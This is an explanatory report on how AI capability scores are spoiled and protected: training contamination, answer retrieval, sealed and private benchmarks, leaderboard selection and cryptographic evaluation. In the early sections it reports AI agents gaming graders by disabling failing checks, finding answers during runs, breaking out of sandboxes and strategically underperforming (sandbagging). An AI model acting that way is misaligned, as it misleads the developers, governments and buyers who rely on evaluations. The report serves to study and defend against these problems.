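# Controlled test conditions and after-the-fact detection in AI capability evaluations

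## What can make a capability score wrong?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or repair a fault in a large program. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published it as guidance for outside testers.

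A capability score is usually the percentage of tasks a model passed. That percentage is misleading if the model saw the answers in training, found them during the test, fooled the grader or deliberately underperformed. Evaluators can design the test to prevent these problems or look for signs of them afterwards.

### How a test produces a number

The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a set of questions with a rule for marking them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand in for something nobody can measure directly. GSM8K, for example, is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is exact match, which means a program marks the model's answer correct if it matches a stored one. About 81% of the benchmarks reviewed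 used exact matching for at least part of the marking, and about 17% used a second language model as a judge.

Agent tests are more complicated. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses each step based on the last one. Evaluators place it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), give it a goal and let it work. The grader then checks what the agent produced. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real past bugs in open-source software, a program checks the repaired code. On Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, the agent has to submit a secret string called the flag. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's messages, reasoning and actions.

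A model's score depends a good deal on its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and on its budget, the amount of text it can process. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a tenfold increase in this budget improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at the highest budget. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

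Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of a dozen companies, most of which tie precautions to what a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" rating for a dangerous capability requires safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" rating halts further development until those safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard. xAI sets its thresholds on public benchmark scores, so a wrong score could directly affect its decisions. Governments also run their own tests, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes evaluations among the risk-management practices for the most advanced models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists procurement specialists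 and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports.

### Four ways to spoil a score

Training contamination happens when a model's training data contains information about the test answers. The model can then repeat a solution that it could not have worked out. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, most developers do not track or disclose such contamination.

Answer retrieval happens during the test, when an agent finds a published solution on the internet or in a file left in the sandbox. It can happen even if the model's training data is clean and the benchmark is newer than the model.

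In grader gaming, an agent gets a passing mark without doing the task. Automatic graders measure a proxy for what the evaluator wants, such as whether code passes a set of checks. An agent can sometimes satisfy only the proxy, for instance by disabling a failing check.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, sort cheating by agents into these last two categories, though they call answer retrieval "solution contamination". CAISI defines this as an agent using information that the test did not intend it to have and that the real situation would not offer. For example, an agent might look up the published fix for a software fault, which a programmer working on a new fault could not do. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate the two categories by asking whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or what the scorer did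 with an answer already settled. The two need different repairs, since cutting off the internet does not fix a badly written grader, and even a flawless grader will pass a copied answer.

(The labels are not standard. OpenAI uses "contamination" for answers in the training data and for answers that an agent finds while browsing, and "reward hacking" for exploiting shortcuts in the task or scorer.)

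None of this requires a view about what the model meant to do. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* likewise uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deception.

Sandbagging is different because its definition includes purpose. This report follows *AI Sandbagging*, which defines it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", where the strategy may be the developer's or the AI system's. A low score alone is poor evidence of sandbagging, because models also fail when they refuse a task, when the task is broken, or when the harness is too weak for them to show what they can do.

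Now take an imaginary test of 100 tasks on which a model scores 70%. Any of these histories would produce that number:

| What happened | Tasks the model can really do | Effect on the mark | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 70 | none | 70% |
| Training contamination | 50 | 20 answers recalled | 70% |
| Answer retrieval | 50 | 20 answers found during the test | 70% |
| Grader gaming | 50 | 20 passes without doing the task | 70% |
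| Sandbagging | 90 | 20 tasks failed on purpose | 70% |

The errors can also offset each other. A model that can do 75 of 100 tasks, recalls the answers to 10 more and deliberately fails 15 also scores 70%. Angulo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two students who both get 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key.

Evaluators who find a leak still don't know the model's true score. Suppose a model scores 70% on a 100-question test, and 40 of the questions it answered correctly were in its training data. Without the leak, it might have solved only 20 of those 40, which would make its true score 50%, or it might have solved all of them, which would make 70% accurate.

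The first three kinds of spoiling raise a score and sandbagging lowers it, so which error is more dangerous depends on how the score will be used. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records has to worry that a model scoring 70 should have scored 50. A government asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to worry that a model scoring 70, or even 30, should have scored 90. For the government, an inflated score mostly causes delay and unneeded precautions, while a deflated one can lead to a dangerous model being used without safeguards. Developers have an incentive to score high on coding benchmarks because that helps sell the product, and to score low on weapons tests because a high score delays it.

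Loopholes in a test can distort rankings, so they matter even when the exact scores don't. NIST points out that if one model exploits a loophole and another does the task as intended, the comparison penalises the second.

### Five routes for a leaked answer

A model can have had the answers to a test in several ways, which Angulo and colleagues divide into five types of contamination. They order the types by remedy, so that each type gets past the characteristic protection against the one before. The scheme first separates information that the model got in training from information it got during the run. It then divides the training cases by what the information was about: the test question, the material behind the question, the event that later resolved it, or the general pattern that such questions follow.

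The familiar case is direct contamination, in which a crawler copies a public benchmark into a training corpus and the model trains on the questions and their answers. A held-out set, meaning questions that evaluators keep from the public and from developers, prevents this as long as the questions stay secret. Searching the corpus for copied wording is a weaker protection because it misses reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to GPT-4's level.

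Derivative contamination occurs when a test's questions are secret but their sources are public. For example, if a private genetics test is built from published case reports that are already in the standard web crawls, a model can connect the patient to the gene from memory. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent this, because the answers were public before the questions were written. Test writers have to trace where each item came from, or write items whose answer no single source contains.

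Tracing sources does not catch temporal contamination. For example, a question might present the evidence available at some past date and ask which gene causes a disease. All the source material predates the discovery of the gene, so checking the sources reveals no problem. But the model's training data runs past the discovery, so the model is recalling the answer when it appears to predict it. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about matters that were still unresolved when the training data ended.

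Distributional contamination occurs when a new question, even one about a new event, follows an old template. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when evaluators rename the characters, change the numbers or add an irrelevant clause. Writing questions after the training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the model has already learned the template. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a set of harmless alterations in advance and report scores on both the original and altered questions. If the hypothetical 70% drops to 55% on the altered questions, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, they consider this evidence, but not proof, that the model was relying on the template.

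This fourth type is the hardest to define. The paper concedes that it works much like a more general complaint, that the test fails to measure what its name suggests. It also treats contamination as dependent on which ability is being claimed. A company whose work consists of problems in exactly that template might reasonably find the 70% informative, but someone who wants to know whether the model can reason should not.

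The taxonomy calls answer retrieval "acquired contamination." Precautions with training data cannot prevent it, because the agent finds the answer during the run, whether in the sandbox, on the web, or somewhere it reaches by breaking out. Cleaning the sandbox addresses the first route, and cutting network access addresses the second. Breaking out defeats the isolation itself, and Angulo and colleagues say nothing yet prevents it. They base that level of the taxonomy on a single incident from July 2026, which they say shows that breakouts are possible but not how often they happen. Because acquired contamination depends on the particular model and setup, a benchmark's developer cannot certify in advance that other people's runs will be clean.

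The paper's central claim is therefore that a held-out test set prevents only the first type of contamination. This seems right for derivative, temporal and distributional contamination, which can occur without the question leaking. The claim is slightly too strong for acquired contamination, because an agent cannot download a test that has never been online. But the agent may still find answers elsewhere, such as in a version history that contains the fix or on a web page about the past bug on which the task is based. Few evaluators report which of these routes they closed, and none of the 38 documents audited in the paper addressed all five types of contamination.

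The scheme doesn't cover grader gaming or sandbagging, because neither requires information about the answer to leak. So an evaluator could close all five routes and still publish a worthless score.

### Arranging the test or looking afterwards

Controlled conditions are arrangements made before or during a test to prevent a particular problem from spoiling the score. Examples include a held-out test set, a sandbox without internet access, and a grader that runs where the agent cannot tamper with it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on previously unseen data. After-the-fact detection means examining the trained model, its answers or the transcripts for signs that something spoiled the score.

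A good control works whether or not the model would have cheated, but it covers only the routes that somebody anticipated. Detection can catch an unanticipated route if it left a trace. Among the possible explanations for the imaginary 70% score, retrieval tends to leave a search query or an opened file, and grader gaming tends to leave an odd edit or command. But a remembered answer may look just like a reasoned one, and twenty deliberate mistakes may look like accidental ones. Angulo and colleagues add that detection can establish that something is wrong but can never rule out a problem.

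Some practices are hard to classify as either controls or after-the-fact detection. One is stating clear rules in the task prompt, which Hamin and Edelman recommend. Angulo and colleagues do not count this as a control, arguing that a test's integrity cannot depend on the obedience of the system being tested. They are right under the definition used here, since an instruction does not make any action impossible. It does make violations easier to recognise in the transcript.

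Live monitoring is harder to classify. A monitor that only records what crosses the sandbox boundary is a form of detection, and Angulo and colleagues classify it that way. A monitor that can stop the run before the agent uses a stolen answer functions as a control, so it belongs with the controlled conditions. But it stops only what it recognises, so it is prone to the same misses and false alarms as a detector.

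Evaluators can train a model further to bring out hidden ability. This is a controlled condition against sandbagging if they plan it for every model and report the resulting score, and it is detection if they try it after a suspiciously low score to see whether performance jumps. Either way, the training can include the test questions, and the model will then do well on them for the wrong reason, which is the problem a held-out set exists to prevent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators in its guidance against adjusting prompts and settings on the items that produce the final score. It suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result, with no overlap between them. This separation matters at least as much when evaluators adjust the model's weights.

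## Do secret or newly written questions keep answers out of training?

A model cannot memorise an answer that never entered its training data. Evaluators try to keep answers out by keeping the questions secret, writing them after the training data's cutoff date, or having a program generate new ones for each test. These methods work well against plain copying, but less well when the answer was already public in some other form. Even a perfectly secret test reveals some information each time it returns a score.

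### How each kind of test works

A held-out set depends on controlling access to the questions, so evaluators run the models themselves and publish only the scores. This control is weaker for the strongest commercial models, because testing them means sending the questions to computers that their developers control.

To keep answers out of training, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, sorts its questions into tiers. Its first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Anyone can download the public puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the foundation also tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 120 puzzles, which it sends to the companies' servers. Another 120 private puzzles decide an annual competition, where entrants submit code that runs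 without an internet connection. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the private set as "theoretically free from leakage" and say the semi-private set carries some risk.

The best-protected tier has no scores from the big commercial models. The top private score in the 2025 competition was 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize separately verified 54% for a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $31 per puzzle. The budgets differ too much for the gap to be evidence for or against leakage. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with what ARC Prize calls "video-game-like environments" and also has a hidden set.

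A live benchmark can be public, because its questions are newer than the training data of the models it tests. LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues launched in 2024, draws on recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and its maintainers periodically replace some of the questions. LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues (2024), takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. To test a model, the evaluator looks up when its training data ends, drops every problem published before then and scores the model on the rest. This method keeps working for newer models only if someone keeps adding problems. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench covers 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so a model whose training data runs past April 2025 could have seen all of them.

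As of late 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT in Sofia maintain MathArena, a live benchmark. Every month they turn newly posted maths papers into questions with a definite final answer, and they retire each edition after three months. A language model screens the abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers, then reads the rest in full and extracts a question from each suitable one. A second automated pass checks, among other things, that the question does not give away its own answer, and a person reviews what remains. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the top score across MathArena's current tests rose within a year from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol). The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 54%. They also compared editions from before and after each model's release and almost always found very consistent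 scores, which suggests that there is little leakage during the few months an edition is active.

Test designers can also generate questions procedurally. They write a template with blanks and a formula for the answer. A program then fills in the blanks with random values and computes the answer, so each evaluation can use new questions. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turns 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates and generates 50 versions of each.

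In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) use language models instead of fixed templates to write questions. One model reads a textbook chapter, builds a chain of solution steps, and then writes a question whose answer follows from the chain. A second model checks the steps, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Experts who worked through a random tenth of the questions found wrong answers in 3% of the machine-learning sample and none in the two finance samples. Evaluators can rerun the process whenever they suspect a leak.

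Evaluators can also ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. The model has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the evaluators need no answer key. But many of the problems in such a test can be solved at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68, and later models may train on them.

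### Answers that were public already

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year across two papers. Similar versions of some 2025 problems were already online when the papers came out in February, so the papers were a less clean test than they had seemed, even though every model then on the market predated them. People who searched the web soon found that the first problem was already on Quora. For *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) then searched systematically with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found 8 of the 30 problems online in a similar form, compared with 1 of 30 for HMMT, another 2025 contest.

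They judged that the eight problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. That seems right for the leading models, which could surely have solved the easy problems anyway, but less so for the weak ones. The smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 20% on that exam, equivalent to six problems, so its entire score could have come from the eight that were already online.

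An idea can be older than its publication date. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), which tests models on how well they predict newly published text, notes that recency alone does not show that such a test is uncontaminated. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds monthly biology questions from journal abstracts that appeared after a model's release. It dates each paper by when it entered the PubMed database instead of by its official publication date, because the PubMed date is closer to when the public could first read the paper. But biologists often post a preprint months before the journal version, and neither date accounts for that.

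Secrecy has the same limitation when the questions rest on published work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) gives a case from the hardest tier of a mostly secret benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by using a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known that the preprint existed. (Looking up papers is within the rules of FrontierMath, so this was not cheating, but the problem turned out to test something other than what its author had in mind.)

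Generated questions stop models from reciting memorised answers but not from relying on memorised templates, which is a form of distributional contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured how much this can matter by adding one irrelevant clause to problems, such as a remark that five of the apples being counted are small. Some models' scores fell by up to 65%. Questions generated from textbooks have a related weakness, because the textbooks are probably in the training data, but this hardly matters if the test is only meant to show whether a model knows corporate finance.

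Each ARC puzzle follows its own rule, which was supposed to make the puzzles immune to contamination. Chollet and colleagues conclude that current models' reasoning still depends on how much relevant knowledge their training covered, and that this creates "new forms of benchmark contamination". ARC's organisers saw a sign of it in late 2025, when a version of Gemini 3 reasoned about a puzzle using ARC's colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, so this kind of test was familiar to it, though it may not have seen the secret puzzles.

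### Questions the developer can see

When evaluators test a commercial model through its API (the interface outside software uses to send it requests), the developer's servers receive the questions but not the answers. Withholding the answers gives some protection to a research-level maths test, but ARC puzzles are easy for people, so a company that kept the 120 grids could have its staff solve them.

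ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree to retain no data. It keeps web search off, since a search query could leak a puzzle onto the web. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap narrows over time, developers may be fitting their models to the semi-private set as well.

The comparison is a blunt instrument, though. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. With two independent random sets of 120 puzzles, a system that can solve half of all such puzzles would miss that range about two times in three by luck alone. Matching the difficulty of the sets removes some of this noise, but a gap of a few points is still weak evidence either way. In the end the semi-private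 tier rests on the companies keeping their word. (Cryptographic methods aim to make that trust unnecessary.)

Outsiders discovered that OpenAI had more access to the FrontierMath benchmark than they had assumed. Epoch AI, a research group, announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch told contributors to avoid handling the problems by email or in shared editing tools. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

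*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding and relayed a second-hand claim that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed much of this in the comments and called the lack of transparency a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the o3 launch. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

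Several commenters replied that a promise not to train on the problems does not address most of the concern. A developer can score dozens of experimental models on the problems and keep the design that does best, so the test influences the model without entering its training data. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this too, saying that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders could not check either assurance.

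Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finishing the holdout at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's o3 result but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout.

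The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy with OpenAI's earlier result as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely. The discrepancy isn't good evidence of a leak, because OpenAI's run may have used a different version of the model, far more computation and a different selection of problems.

The holdout gives a more direct test. By Epoch's count in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems along with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 entirely to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores were as follows:

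| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction from what a leak would produce, which is mildly reassuring. But with only 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so even inflation of 10 points would usually go undetected. The holdout could reveal wholesale memorisation, but not a gain of a few points from OpenAI picking designs that did well on the problems.

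### How scores give a secret test away

A developer can also fit a model to a test without seeing any of it, as long as they can keep submitting answers and getting scores back. For example, someone could submit 100 randomly filled answer sheets to a secret test of 500 yes-or-no questions. Each would score close to 50%. If they reversed every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then took the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets, the combined sheet would score about 64%. This works because each score gives a little information about the answer key, and the majority vote combines it.

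AI developers are more likely to take the milder step of testing several variants of a model and publishing the best result. The resulting inflation can be worked out from the score's standard error. If a model would get a share *p* right across all the questions evaluators might have asked, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true score of 50% on 500 questions, that is √(0.25/500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points.

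Suppose 27 variants are equally able and their errors are independent. The largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant should score about 2.0 × 2.24 ≈ 4.5 points too high even if nobody cheated. The excess is about 3.4 points with 10 variants and 1.3 with two.

Real variants have correlated errors because they share most of their training and take the same 500 questions. A set that happens to suit one probably suits the rest. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, each error has a part shared by all the variants and a part unique to one, and the unique part is √(1 − ρ) times as large as the whole error. Picking the winner selects only for the unique part, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the expected inflation, from 4.5 points to about 2.2.

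The number 27 comes from LMArena, a leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold scores they didn't like. To show how much luck was involved, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 rating points apart. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from these comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a separate test with similar prompts.

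LMArena replied that it had publicly described its pre-release testing since March 2024, and that the process was not unfair just because one company chose to submit more models than another. It disputed the paper's count of open models and rejected its simulations of best-of-many selection, arguing that variants differ in quality and that the winner may actually be the best one.

Choosing the model variant that users prefer is ordinary product development, and part of the winner's lead is usually real. But if the votes that picked the winner also count towards its published rating, that rating will be too high on average. Developers can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of votes and reporting its rating on another. Votes that arrive after release gradually correct the rating, provided that the model on the leaderboard is the one the company released.

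To limit how much scores reveal about the answers, Blum and Hardt propose in "The Ladder" (2015) that a leaderboard show a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old one. The random-guessing attack then fails, because most submissions produce no information. They prove that after *k* submissions to a test with *n* examples, the error in the leaderboard's best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if each submission depends on all the earlier feedback.

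Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, from the same year, compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the analyst gets the training result back and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, which can happen at most *B* times. Keeping every answer to *m* queries within an error of τ requires on the order of √*B* × log(*m*)/τ² holdout examples, leaving out smaller factors.

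Because these guarantees hold against a determined attacker, they are weak for small tests. Ignoring constants, the Ladder's error bound for 500 questions and 27 submissions is about 27 percentage points. A reusable holdout that allows 1,000 queries, 25 disagreements and an error of 5 points would need roughly 14,000 questions, while most hard AI benchmarks have a few hundred.

In practice, people seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout and a separate part decides the final ranking. If repeated feedback had caused substantial overfitting, scores on the second part should have been clearly worse. They found little evidence of this, and the exceptions tended to involve small test sets or test data whose two parts differed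 in makeup. The finding is reassuring for large tests with honest participants, but it is weaker evidence about a 43-problem benchmark whose result features in a product launch.

### What fresh questions cost

Good new questions are scarce, so fresh tests tend to be small. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of Epoch's two runs, and eight different problems across both.

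Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance variation between a model's attempts at the same question, but not the effect of which questions came up. In the 2025 MathArena results, the top three models averaged within 1.5 points of each other over 143 problems, with a published margin of error of about 2.7 points each. That margin matches a calculation that treats each of the four attempts at a problem as a separate problem. Counting each problem only once would double the margin, and the right figure is somewhere in between.

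Difficulty also drifts from one edition to the next. Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, found that models did markedly worse on more recent problems from a maths forum, and suggested that the models had seen the older ones in training. Another possibility is that the newer problems are harder. Balunović and colleagues had a neat way to separate the two explanations for the AIME, since thousands of people sit it each year. They compared the scores that equally ranked human contestants got in 2024 and 2025, and used this to work out how models should have done. Most models beat the resulting prediction for the 2024 exam by 10 to 20 points, and one beat it by nearly 60. Few benchmarks come with a human control group of this kind. (Evaluators can also write a fresh twin of an old test to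 look for memorisation, but that is a method of detection.)

Renewing a test every month costs money. One edition of MathArena's final-answer test takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human review, not counting the cost of running the tested models. The maintainers had to skip July 2026 for lack of funds. Secret tests cost more to build. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, had a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

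Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that constant revision makes it harder to compare models over time. In August 2026, MathArena made its questions harder and began giving models a coding environment, so scores from June and September measure somewhat different things. An evaluator can rerun older models on the new edition, but only while their developers still offer them, and some of those models will be more likely than others to have trained on the new questions.

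Al-Lawati and colleagues also object that private tests make independent checking harder, and FrontierMath's history supports them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the second version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. The changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on that tier in the first version can't be compared with scores from the second. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the same tier in mid-2026. Much of that rise is surely real improvement, but the corrections make it hard to say how much. Epoch has made only 12 of the problems public, so outside mathematicians had little chance of finding the errors sooner.

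## What do sealed, proctored and double-blind tests add?

Even with a secret test, either the evaluator or the developer has to trust the other. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust the developer with the questions. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) and trust them to protect a very expensive secret. Developers rarely take that risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

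Some proposed designs fix the order of events so that nobody can fit a model to the questions. Others run the test without revealing either side's secret to the other.

### Sealed questions and frozen models

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an event modelled on the school olympiads. Organisers publish a syllabus with the input format, the time and length limits and the scoring policy, but not the kinds of task. They collect tasks through an open call and bar the task authors from entering models. They put the chosen tasks in an encrypted archive and publish its hash, a short string computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. Developers commit to one version of their model before seeing any task. The organisers then run every entry through the same harness and afterwards release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

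Requiring each developer to name one model before the questions are opened would prevent the kind of selection that Meta could make among its 27 variants on LMArena. The developer couldn't pick the variant that happens to suit the questions. But the rule works only if each developer gets a single entry, since a developer with ten entries under different names could again choose the best one.

The hash shows that nobody changed the tasks after sealing. It can't show that nobody leaked them.

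Commercial models are harder to handle than open-weight models, which organisers can run themselves. A company that guards its weights will offer only an endpoint, an address that accepts questions and returns answers. The company could use a different model or an undisclosed tool behind that endpoint, and Cruz and Aji concede that version commitments can't detect this. Repeating a few questions through the harness might reveal that the company swapped models halfway through, but not that it used the wrong model from the start. Cruz and Aji would therefore report endpoint results as a lower tier of assurance. Their proposal includes no results from an actual event.

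Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose PeerBench, which spreads the test-writing over many people, called validators. A round takes about a month:

1. Each validator puts down a deposit, writes private questions and a scoring rule, and publishes a hash of both.
2. The validator puts the questions to models that came out before the writing began, and publishes a hash of the answers.
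3. A public source of random numbers picks some of the questions for early release. Other validators check these against the hashes and rerun them.
4. At the end of the round, validators publish everything and retire the questions. They rate each other's tests, and a model's final score is an average weighted by those ratings.
5. Validators whose reputation falls too low lose their deposit.

The random draw comes after the hashes, so validators can't know in advance which results will be audited. If one of them falsified 5 results out of 100, an audit of 10 random questions would include at least one of the five about 42% of the time, and the full release would let others check the rest.

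The paper calls for running models in a sealed sandbox, but in the procedure it describes, validators send their questions to the providers' own endpoints, so providers still see them. Retiring the questions each month limits their value to providers. The reputation system raises reviewers' standing when their ratings are close to the final consensus, which rewards them for agreeing with the majority even when the majority has misjudged an unusual test. A prototype is online, but Wohnig and colleagues leave the details of scoring to future work and report no results.

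### Competitions on the organiser's machines

Competitions have a much longer record. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, draw on more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, the Google-owned platform where they work or used to work. Their rule of thumb is that a test has leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that standard, every test run through an API leaks. In the contests they favour, entrants submit their code and models, and the organiser runs them on machines with no network access. The organiser tests all entries on the new questions at the same time, so the questions can't leak between one entry's test and another's.

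Some contests ask for answers that don't exist yet. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize froze coding models for three months and then tested them on software issues reported in the meantime. This approach is stronger than keeping existing answers secret, because there are no answers to steal. It rules out temporal contamination, but it doesn't stop a model from relying on familiar templates.

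TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that the first winner of the Konwinski Prize had solved 7.5% of the problems, at a time when the best systems scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The gap could have causes other than contamination. The prize ran its entries offline with limited computing power, which favoured small open models, and its problems may have been harder.

Running a test on isolated machines also doesn't fix a leak inside the test data. In one Kaggle contest, entrants had to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The simulated signals also had a slightly lower numerical precision than the background, which was enough to identify them. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the test data.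 Sculley and colleagues say that competent, careful teams built these contests. They credit the crowd of competitors with finding such leaks quickly, which is after-the-fact detection by people with a strong motive to look.

Requiring entrants to hand over their models is the more serious limitation for testing the leading ones, because Google's competitors are unlikely to give their weights to a platform Google owns.

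### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, built a system for private benchmarking at Microsoft Research India that supports five arrangements. They timed three of them on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Who can see the weights | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
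| Developer runs the model behind an API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | not timed |
| Evaluator runs an open model | Evaluator | Everyone | not timed |
| Trusted third party runs the test | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | 0.0530 |
| Secure hardware | Evaluator | Developer | 0.0535 |
| Multi-party computation | Evaluator | Developer | 12.3 |

In secure multi-party computation, the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages to work out the result without either side learning the other's input. The protection is mathematical, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. But it was about 230 times slower than the third-party arrangement, and the 5,153 questions required about 199 terabytes of traffic instead of 26 gigabytes. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, and the most efficient versions assume that both follow the protocol.

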